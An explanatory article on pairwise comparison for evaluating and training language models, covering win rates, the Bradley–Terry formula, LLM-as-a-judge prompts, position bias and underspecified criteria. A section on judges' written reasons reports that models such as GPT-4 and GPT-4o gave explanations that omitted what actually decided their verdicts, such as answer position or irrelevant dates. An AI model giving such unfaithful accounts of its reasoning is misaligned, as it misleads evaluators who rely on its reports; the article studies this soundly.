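# Pairwise comparison of language model outputs, and what counts as better

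## What is a pairwise comparison?

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees one input and two outputs and says which output is better. Researchers use the method to evaluate large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tasks that have no list of correct answers. Developers also use it to train those models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. A user asked for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One model gave "increasing the money supply" as its first example and repeated the phrase, slightly padded, for the other two. The other model explained the effects on mortgage and car loan interest rates, inflation, and employment. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, read the conversation with both answers and picked the second as "more helpful,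 relevant, and detailed."

The input is the question and any conversation before it. Each answer is an output, which many papers call a "response". GPT-4 is the judge, and its choice is the verdict. A verdict can be first, second or, if the evaluator allows it, a tie.

Evaluators usually repeat the comparison over many inputs and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's outputs win against another model's. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 52 comparisons out of 80, loses 20 and ties 8. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 70%, while dropping the ties gives 72%. Zheng and colleagues left ties out of some of their win rates, so readers may want to check which convention a published figure follows.

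A pairwise comparison gives only a relative verdict, so the winner may still be poor. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the outputs of two anonymous models, therefore lets them vote for either output, a tie or "both are bad." *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million of the site's votes, all on pairs of models that had not changed since release. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet across 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so voters had become harder to please without changing which model they preferred.

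The judge can be a person, either a volunteer or a paid labeler who follows instructions. It can also be a language model prompted for a verdict, as in the Federal Reserve example. The main attraction of prompted models is that they are cheaper. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of annotating 1,000 outputs with them at $6, about a fiftieth of what human annotators cost. The judge can also be a model trained on earlier human choices, usually called a reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) built one from people's choices between summaries. A reward model scores each output separately, but it is trained so that the difference between two scores predicts which output a person would pick.

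### Tasks without an answer key

A program can't mark a travel blog post or advice on neater handwriting the way it marks a multiple-choice test, because many different outputs would be acceptable. The older workaround was to have a person write a reference text, then count the words and short phrases that the output shared with it. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, and BLEU, its counterpart in translation, both work this way.

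A Reddit post that Stiennon and colleagues used shows how scoring a summary by its overlap with a reference can go wrong. In the post, a young man asks for tips before a first date at the beach and writes that he is really nervous and excited. His own one-line summary, which serves as the reference, describes him as "terrified." A model's summary describes him as "a bit nervous and excited." The model's wording is arguably more faithful to the post, but it adds nothing to the overlap with the reference.

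The problem also appears in large samples. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that it could hardly identify the ones people liked, although earlier work had found that it tracks human opinion well when averaged over whole systems. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often ROUGE and their labelers picked the same summary from a pair. They agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples. On summaries from the better model, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

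More references would help in principle, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out that it is hard to collect a set that covers the space of valid outputs. A pairwise comparison needs no reference. The judge only has to recognise the better of two outputs, which people can often do even if they could not have written either. Thousands of raters also don't have to agree on what a seven out of ten means, which is the reason Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave for asking visitors to compare outputs rather than score them.

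### From handwriting to chatbots

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) used pairwise comparison to measure things for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. He started from the fact that the same observer will give different verdicts on the same two specimens on different occasions, and he used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are. They lie far apart on his scale if observers prefer one nearly every time, and close together if the verdicts split almost evenly. His law converts the proportion of verdicts favoring one specimen into a distance, assuming that an observer's impressions of each specimen follow a bell curve around a typical value. He also required the experimenter to specify beforehand what the observer is to compare, a step that modern users of the method often skip.

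In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula for the same kind of data. Ernst Zermelo had already arrived at it in 1929 while working on chess tournaments, as Bradley acknowledges in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where comparing a few samples at a time keeps the taster from tiring. In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each judged every pair of diets five times. The first taster chose diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. Adding their results together gave the diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which made the diets look much alike and hid the tasters' differing preferences.

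Researchers who evaluate search engines took up pairwise comparison around 1990, as an alternative to having assessors grade each document separately. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) gives an example of what grades can miss. Assessors had given the top grade to 55 passages that answered a question about foods high in iron. Three of these were plainly unequal when set side by side, because only one gave a comprehensive list.

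Comparisons then became a way to train AI systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They fitted a reward model to people's choices and trained the system to earn high rewards from it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to language models with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries. People preferred the resulting small model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

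In 2023 pairwise comparison became a standard way to evaluate chatbots, through three projects that began within months of one another:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and its best-known use is with GPT-4 as the judge.
- Chatbot Arena opened in April of that year with human judges who bring their own questions. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes, and by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), more than 3 million.
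- AlpacaEval grew out of the AlpacaFarm project. It pits each model against a fixed baseline model on 805 instructions. Its judge, a version of GPT-4, returns a probability of preferring the evaluated model's output, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself scores exactly 50%.

In 2026 developers still train models on comparisons, and buyers still consult leaderboards based on people's votes. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, now also ranks models that generate images and code. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table for 16–22 November with 1527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) objects that such rankings average over all users and so implicitly assume that everyone wants the same thing. That assumption can hide differences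 in what people prefer, as the pork tasters show on a small scale.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Bradley and Terry's formula is what connects individual verdicts to scores like 1527. It gives each item a single score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(X beats Y) = logistic(score of X − score of Y), where logistic(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If X scores 1 more than Y, X wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

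In practice the evaluator starts with the verdicts and uses a computer to find the scores that make them most probable. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, using an equivalent form of the formula. Each version has a positive "worth", whose logarithm is the score, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two versions' combined worth. Version 2 had an estimated worth of 0.519 and version 1 had 0.108, so the formula predicts that tasters choose version 2 over version 1 in 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or 83%, of comparisons. They had done so in 112 of 140, or 80%. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4, but their results against the other two versions imply that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. Thurstone's bell curve gives very similar results on most data, and Bradley preferred the logistic version largely because statisticians had developed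 more extensions of it.

Reward models use the same formula, with a neural network supplying the scores. During training, the network scores both outputs of a pair that a person has judged. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen output 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected output 1 point higher. Training adjusts the network to reduce this penalty. Over tens of thousands of pairs, these adjustments make the scores agree more often with human choices.

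The formula idealises the judge. As the gap between scores grows, the predicted chance of an upset falls toward zero, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the stronger side's chance of winning at 95%. More fundamentally, the formula assumes that one score per item is enough, and real verdicts can violate that too.

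Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A gap of 1 in the formula above equals about 174 Elo points. On that scale, Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon means an expected win rate of 51%. Even against the model tied for eighteenth place, 37 points behind, the leader's expected win rate is only about 55% of decided comparisons.

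### Two outputs or two models

GPT-4's verdict on the Federal Reserve answers compared two pieces of text, not the models that wrote them, although the weaker text did come from the weaker model. A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, so both outputs in a pair can come from one model. For one of their experiments, Zheng and colleagues made pairs by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question. The training pairs in AlpacaFarm also came from a single model. A judge can still prefer one output in such a pair, even though there is no second model to compare.

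A comparison between models averages verdicts over many inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are included. AlpacaEval's instructions are modeled on requests that people typed into one demonstration website, while Arena uses whatever its visitors ask. A model that writes good code and dull prose could lead on one set of inputs and trail on another, even if every verdict is correct.

The claim also depends on the number of verdicts. With 805 win-or-lose verdicts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Narrowing that to one point takes roughly 9,600 verdicts, and the top two models on the November leaderboard are only one point from an even match. IT之家 therefore treats scores within the margin of error as tied, and describes the ranking as a reflection of users' preferences, not a test of absolute ability.

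## How does a language model choose between two outputs?

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software running it picks one and adds it to the text. A verdict comes about the same way. One call to a judge has four steps:

1. A program fills a template with the instructions, the input and the two outputs, each under a label such as "A" or "B".
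2. The judge writes its reasons, if the instructions ask for them.
3. The judge writes a label.
4. A second program finds the label in the judge's text and records the verdict.

The last step can fail because judges do not always follow the required format. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models mark solutions as correct or incorrect, and a parser tries six patterns in turn to find the verdict. It looks first for a verdict in a box and last for the final appearance of either word in the text. When a pattern matches more than once, the parser uses the last match, on the assumption that a model's final statement is its verdict. If nothing matches, the verdict is undefined.

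### The MT-Bench prompt

Researchers still reuse the pairwise prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench in 2023. It has these parts:

- **Role and task.** The model is to act as "an impartial judge" and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better.
- **Factors.** The prompt lists six qualities to consider, such as helpfulness and accuracy.
- **Reasons.** The judge should begin by comparing the two outputs in a short explanation.
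- **Warnings.** The order of the outputs, their length and the assistants' names should not affect the verdict.
- **Format.** The judge ends with a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. Double brackets seldom occur in ordinary prose, so a program can find them easily.
- **Material.** The user's question comes next, then the two outputs, with marker lines to show where each one starts and ends.

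The warnings are only requests. With this prompt, GPT-4 still changed its verdict on some pairs when the outputs traded places.

The layout of the prompt also matters. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, and Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts. GPT-4, the judge, had trouble locating the earlier answer that a follow-up referred to. The researchers largely solved this by showing both complete conversations in one prompt and telling GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

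### Label or probabilities

The simplest way to read a verdict is to take the label. The alternative is to look at the probabilities the model computed just before it wrote the label. With two labels, the usual formula is

P(first) = q(A) / (q(A) + q(B))

where q(A) is the probability of the token "A" at that position. If q(A) is 0.60 and q(B) is 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, P(first) is 0.75. *SCOPE* (2026) reads its judges this way.

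The label loses most of this information, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "first". Suppose a judge compares models X and Y on three inputs and gives X's outputs probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05. By label, X wins two out of three, or 67%, but its average probability is 36%, which puts Y ahead. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies yes-or-no verdicts, calls the plain label a "one-bit degradation" of the probability.

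For a single call with two possible labels, taking the more likely label and comparing the probabilities give the same winner. The probabilities help when an evaluator combines several calls. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave judge models every pair in both orders. If the evaluator keeps only the labels, two conflicting verdicts make a tie. If the evaluator averages the probabilities first, an output that gets 0.95 in one order and 0.40 in the other wins with an average of 0.675. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which the better output is known, averaging first raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties counting half. For GPT-4o, a stronger judge with fewer conflicts to resolve, a similar change added less than one point. Across all their experiments, which also covered scoring, the average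 of the distribution did better than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases.

Ideally, a probability of 0.7 would mean that 70% of people prefer that output, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges toward this target. Without such training, the probabilities can be far off. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) checked 490 pairs. Where the label probabilities for output A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time. In the middle of the range, A won less often as its probability rose. It won 57% of the pairs where the probability averaged 0.31, 38% where it averaged 0.50 and 36% where it averaged 0.69, though some of these groups may be small. Asking the judge to state a probability in its answer reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

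To save money, some evaluation software reads the label probabilities at the first token without letting the judge write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested what happens when the judge would not have started with a label. With three small Qwen3 models, this was the case for 12% to 49% of pairs on a benchmark of technical questions. The software still returns a verdict for these pairs, but the verdict isn't meaningful. Across 924 such pairs, the forced reading picked the same position in both orders 829 times, and 827 of those times it picked the first. Accuracy hardly suffered, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs anyway, but anyone measuring position bias this way would overstate it. The choice of labels also affected how often the judge started with one. Qwen3-8B did so on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and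 Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2.

Villuri and colleagues tested only small open models, because the companies that sell access to frontier judges do not expose these probabilities. An evaluator using those judges has to accept the label, ask the judge to state a probability, or repeat the call and count the verdicts.

### Reasons, solving first and reference answers

Most language models write from left to right, so reasons can influence the label only if they come before it. Evidence on whether asking for reasons first improves judgments is mixed. In the RewardBench comparisons by Wang and colleagues, writing reasons first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% and lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that, on hard pairs, weaker judges often became much less consistent without reasons, while a few strong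 ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about as consistent or improved slightly. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), a study of fact-checking, putting the justification before the verdict changed accuracy by less than three points and lowered it for one of the three models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that writing reasons before the verdict can do harm because the judge commits to one line of argument and loses its initial uncertainty. GPT-4o's label probabilities had an average standard deviation of 0.065 without reasons and 0.002 with them. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) makes the same point about a judge with four possible verdicts, saying that a label written after the reasons "transcribes" a decision the judge has already made in prose. An evaluator who wants informative probabilities may therefore have to ask for the label without reasons.

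The outputs being compared can also mislead the judge's reasoning. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One output put the total at $115 and the other at $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second output correct. When given the question without the outputs, it gave the right answer, $280.

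They tried two remedies on ten math questions, judging each pair in both orders, and counted how often GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer:

| Prompt | Wrong gradings out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Default, with a short explanation before the label | 14 |
| Judge solves the problem first, then compares | 6 |
| Judge sees a reference answer | 3 |

The reference was GPT-4's own solution, written in a separate call. It probably helped because GPT-4 wrote it before seeing the outputs. When GPT-4 solved the problem with the outputs in view, it often repeated their mistakes. Twenty gradings are too few to say much about the gap between 6 and 3, but the drop from 14 is large. If the judge solves the problem incorrectly, the reference will be wrong too. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges tend to be more accurate on questions they can answer themselves, though this was for outputs judged one at a time.

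This test is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so much of what the "solve first" prompt asked for now happens by default. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured the difference by switching the reasoning mode of small Qwen3 models on and off. The model with 4 billion parameters had these accuracies on three parts of RewardBench:

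| Set-up | Hard chat pairs | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Off, with a reference answer | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| Off, with a rubric | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning on | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning used about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation and did better than a reference answer from a stronger model on two of the three parts. On the third, safety, a rubric did best. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy, which a judge can't work out by thinking harder. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was too weak for reasoning to help enough, and its accuracy stayed below 50% on the hard chat pairs.

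With a reasoning model, the order in which the prompt asks for the explanation and the label should also matter less, because the model has already reasoned before writing either. But it reasons with both outputs in its context, so an error in either one could still carry over into its reasoning.

### Judges trained to compare

An evaluator can also train a language model specifically to judge. Such a judge can read a rubric and write reasons for its choice, whereas a reward model returns only a score. Early examples are PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus.

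In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model in three stages. The model first learned to follow a rubric from worked examples. It then learned to prefer sound judgments over ones swayed by order, length or formatting. Finally, it was rewarded for giving compatible results whether it compared two outputs or scored them separately. The version with 8 billion parameters matched human verdicts on 76.8% of the PandaLM test set, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from and 72.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, a general model nine times as large. The larger model remained slightly ahead on the JudgeLM test set, so specialized training can make up for a large difference in size on some tests but not all.

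Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts can reinforce bad reasons along with good ones, because a judge that guesses between two outputs is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with math problems, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. To address this problem, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by a second reward for giving the reasons that people gave, so a correct verdict with none of those reasons receives no reward.

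### Judges that operate the outputs

Reading isn't enough to judge some outputs. A browser game, for example, can have tidy code and still freeze when the player reaches the second level. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026), an AI agent uses each website before a judge compares them. The agent takes up to 30 actions per site, such as clicking, typing or pressing keys, and sees a screenshot after each one. The judge then receives the user's request, the code of both sites and the records of what happened on each.

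Chi and colleagues tested this on 6,858 pairs of websites from Arena, where users had tried both sites and picked one. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash matched the user's choice 65.6% of the time from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with the agent's record. Even random clicking and typing produced part of the gain. But with GPT 5.6 Luna as the judge, interaction made no significant difference. Chi and colleagues speculate that this model is very good at reading code and poor at using images.

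A reward model trained on such records reached about 70%, and it did nearly as well without seeing the code. Interaction therefore seems to provide real evidence, but the gain is at most 3.5 points, which is modest given that it requires running an agent on every site.

### Do the written reasons show what decided the verdict?

Reasons that come before the label can clearly affect it. Villuri and colleagues saw judges start with the label for one output, give reasons for preferring the other, and end by choosing the other. This happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where the judge gave a label first. The changes in accuracy when evaluators add or remove reasons also suggest that reasons affect the label.

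The reasons a model gives for its choice can still be incomplete. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the first answer because it was more detailed and covered "a wider range of topics." When they swapped the answers, GPT-4 preferred the other one, now in first place, and gave the same justification. Position evidently determined the choice, but GPT-4 didn't mention position in either explanation.

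Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, looked for such omissions systematically. They attached irrelevant notes to the outputs, for instance that one was from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the notes without changing the outputs. On factual questions, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first output by 30 percentage points, yet its reasons never mentioned them. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate shifted by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Some judges did mention them, such as Qwen3-235B, which did so in 57% of its reasons on factual questions but only 5% on creative writing.

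Reasons also cited information that had little effect on the verdict. When the notes gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, although swapping the notes barely changed its verdicts. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the label before the reason, so these reasons could not have influenced the verdict. Reasons written first might explain the verdict more accurately, but those in the etiquette example came first and still didn't mention the position.

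Looking inside the model does not show how it chooses either. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 50 judges on pairs where the worse output looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier that read the judges' internal activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, reached 84.6%. Much of that accuracy came from surface cues, since always choosing the shorter output would have scored 79.9%. But the classifier still reached 68.6% after the influence of length and eight other surface features was removed, so the activations contained some relevant information that the verdicts did not reflect. Editing the activations could also change a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that neither result establishes which information a judge actually used.

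To find out whether something influenced a verdict, an evaluator should therefore change it and run the comparison again. The written reasons are more useful as claims to check; for example, anyone can add up $100, $90 and $90. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) propose a way to make such reasons more dependable. Their judge first writes notes on each output, with quotations from the source, and can't edit them afterward. It then scores and ranks the outputs from those notes alone. Misleading labels about who wrote a summary affected this judge's verdicts and explanations less than an ordinary judge's.

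## What does "better" mean when no criterion is given?

A claim that one thing is better than another is incomplete until someone says in what respect. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the example of someone who says that Mozart is better than Michelangelo without saying whether he is better at chess, at spelling or in creativity. Chang calls the missing part a "covering consideration", which can be a single quality or a list. "Goodness as a career", for example, covers the salary, how interesting the work is and how much time it leaves for family. A judge who has to pick the better output without a criterion faces such a list, but doesn't know what is on it or how much each item counts.

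### The underspecification argument

The argument that such a question often has no single answer rests on three premises:

1. Two outputs usually differ in several respects.
2. Those respects can favor different outputs.
3. Users rarely state in the input how to weigh them.

If all three hold, "which output is better?" has no single answer until someone adds a criterion, a set of weights or some information about the user.

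Suppose a user asks how antibiotics work against bacteria. One model replies in two correct sentences. Another writes six paragraphs on the main classes of antibiotics, on resistance and on why the drugs don't work against viruses, but lists tetracycline among the drugs that attack the cell wall. (It actually stops bacteria from making proteins.)

The first premise holds here because the outputs differ in accuracy, coverage and reading time. It would fail for a request such as "7 × 8, number only", where the outputs can differ almost only in whether they are right.

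The second premise holds because the short output is more accurate and the long one covers more. If the long output had no error and the user had time to read it, the conflict would disappear. Pairs without a conflict can be common. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as unit conversions, and scored them on five pass-or-fail criteria. In 61% of the pairs, one output was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The criteria conflicted in 32%, and the rest were equal. These shares depend on how the researchers generated the answers, and the criteria probably conflict more often for longer texts, which can differ in more ways.

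The third premise holds because the user didn't say who was asking or why. If the user had added "in two sentences" or "for a lesson I'm planning", that would have largely settled which output was better.

A small calculation shows why the weights matter. Say that everyone gives the short output 10 for accuracy and 4 for coverage, and the long one 8 and 9. If accuracy gets a share *a* of the weight and coverage gets the rest, the short output leads by

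2*a* − 5(1 − *a*) = 7*a* − 5

The short output therefore wins only if accuracy gets more than 5/7 of the weight, or about 71%. Two judges who agree on every score can still disagree about the winner if they weight the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues propose that a rubric supports an output only if that output wins under every weighting the rubric allows. By that standard, a rubric that gives accuracy at least 80% of the weight supports the short output, but one that only requires accuracy to have the larger weight supports neither, because it allows weightings on both sides of 71%.

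### Intent and context

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons of outputs require a non-basic judgment, because further information could reverse it. For example, a doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice on etiquette varies from place to place.

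Taken strictly, Sen's definition makes almost every verdict non-basic. Even a correct sum can lose to a wrong one if a teacher wants samples of typical mistakes. A more useful test is whether an ordinary circumstance would reverse the verdict. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 comparisons to test whether models consider such circumstances when judging. It presents each pair of outputs with two contexts that favor opposite winners. One pair responds to a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first output covers nutrition and history, which suits a student in a nutrition class. The second covers sales and the restaurant industry, which suits a student preparing for a business competition. In a small check, people who saw the context chose the intended output at least 95% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo wrote these examples to produce reversals, so they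 don't show how often reversals occur in practice.

Pitis and colleagues also describe the problem with a model. A user has an intent *i*, which determines how useful each output *y* would be, written u(*i*, *y*). The preference then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with usefulness as the score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given *i*) = logistic(u(*i*, y₁) − u(*i*, y₂))

The user's input shows only part of their intent, so a judge has to infer the intent from the input before comparing the outputs.

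In the antibiotics example, suppose that 60% of the people who ask this question want a quick explanation, and the short output is 1 point more useful to them. The other 40% are planning a lesson, and the long output is 2 points more useful to them. By the formula, the first group chooses the short output 73% of the time and the second chooses it 12%. Overall, the short output wins 49% of comparisons. Someone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that the outputs were about equally good, although each group clearly prefers a different one.

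Even an evaluator who knew every user's intent would have to decide whether to prefer the output that serves more users better or the one with the higher total usefulness. Here, the short output serves most users better, but the long one is more useful on average, by 0.2 points.

Human annotators agree on only about 65% of choices between two outputs. Pitis and colleagues see missing context as one cause of the disagreement, and carelessness is presumably another.

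### Misreading the context and misjudging within it

The model separates two ways in which a judge can go wrong. Let D be the true gap in usefulness between the outputs and E the judge's estimate of it. If the true context is *c* and the judge assumes *g*, then

|D(*c*) − E(*g*)| ≤ |D(*c*) − E(*c*)| + |E(*c*) − E(*g*)|

The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even with the correct context. The second is how far its estimate moves because it used the wrong one. The proof adds and subtracts E(*c*) and applies the triangle inequality.

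Suppose the user is planning a lesson and the true gap is −2, where negative numbers favor the long output. The judge assumes the user wants a quick explanation and estimates +1, an error of 3. If it had been told about the lesson, it would have estimated −1.5. So 2.5 of the error comes from misreading the context, and the other 0.5 from misjudging the outputs within that context. A sentence about the lesson would therefore remove most of the error, while making the judge better at assessing explanations would help little.

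When several contexts are possible, a similar bound holds with weighted sums of the judge's errors. An error within a context is weighted by how likely that context is. An error about a context's likelihood is weighted by the size of the gap the judge estimates there, so it is harmless if the judge sees no difference between the outputs in that context.

The formula gives only an upper limit, because the two errors can partly cancel. When they do, supplying the context could make a particular estimate worse. More detailed contexts also shift the difficulty from judging the outputs to guessing the context. For example, a context that named the preferred output would leave nothing to judge once the judge had guessed it.

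### Judging with and without context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined how often benchmark inputs leave out this kind of information. They had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five datasets, most of them from Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, by type, and a query could belong to more than one type.

| Kind of query | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76% |
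| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 19% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 2% |

An open-ended query can still have a clearly better answer, so the 76% doesn't show how often the winner is in doubt. Malaviya and colleagues also used three models to classify each query by whether context would help in answering it. For 1,881 queries, or 53%, all three outputs were yes. The 53% is closer to the share of queries where the winner is in doubt, although context can help in answering a query without changing which response is better.

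For these queries, the models wrote follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. A request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland led to questions about budget, preferred activities and travel companions. The researchers kept only questions that all three models rated important, about nine per query. Human annotators checked a sample and found about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, and the resulting list served as the context.

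Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the judges saw the context for the query. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, both the models and the judges saw it. Five model judges assessed each pair of models. Human judges gave 2,700 ratings, three for each of 100 examples per condition and pair.

Context made the judges more consistent with one another. The share of verdicts that matched the majority verdict on the same pair of outputs rose by 3 to 11 percentage points among model judges and by 3 to 9 points among people, although only one of the six increases among people was statistically significant. The share of the judges' reasons that concerned surface features, such as style and tone, also fell by 5 to 7 points.

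The win rates changed as well. Each cell below gives the first model's wins and then the second's, in percent, with ties making up the rest:

| Models | Judges | No context | Judges see it | Judges and models see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
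| | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
| | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The middle condition is the best test of the underspecification argument, because the models still answered without context and only the judges' information changed. With model judges, the leading model changed in two pairs, and a near tie between Claude and Llama became a ten-point lead for Llama. With human judges, the same model stayed ahead in all three pairs. The leader changed in two of these pairs when the models saw the context too, but then the outputs were also different. Those reversals may show that GPT-4o and Gemma adapt better to what a user wants, which is a separate ability. Each human figure is based on at most 100 queries, so smaller effects could also have gone undetected.

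The experiment changed the judges' instructions as well as the context. Without context, the model judges were told only to choose the better response. With context, they were told to check each follow-up answer and choose the output that satisfied more of these constraints and was the most relevant and complete. Human judges also had to go through the constraints before choosing. Some of the added agreement may therefore come from having a checklist, whatever is on it. That would still support the general argument, since a checklist is a criterion, but the possibility makes the effect of knowing the user harder to isolate.

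If nobody supplies a context, the response has to rest on an assumed one. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default outputs suited different kinds of users. The outputs seemed to suit people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, and Western, higher-income, and young or middle-aged users better than others. The evidence is tentative, since the correlation between Gemini's ratings and people's ranged from 0.65 for age down to 0.28 for income. If the pattern is real, a comparison without context partly measures which response better suits the kind of user the judge has in mind.

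### The criterion inside a default prompt

A standard prompt often contains a criterion, even though evaluators who use it may think they have left the criterion open. The MT-Bench prompt lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" for the judge to consider. In the antibiotics example, accuracy favors the short output, while depth and detail favor the long one. The prompt includes no weights, and the words "factors such as" before the list allow the judge to add other qualities.

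For math and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues used a prompt with a different list of criteria, one that mentions only correctness and helpfulness. The short output would have had a better chance if that list had been used for the antibiotics question. An evaluator who chooses a template is therefore deciding what counts as better, even if they copied it without reading it closely.

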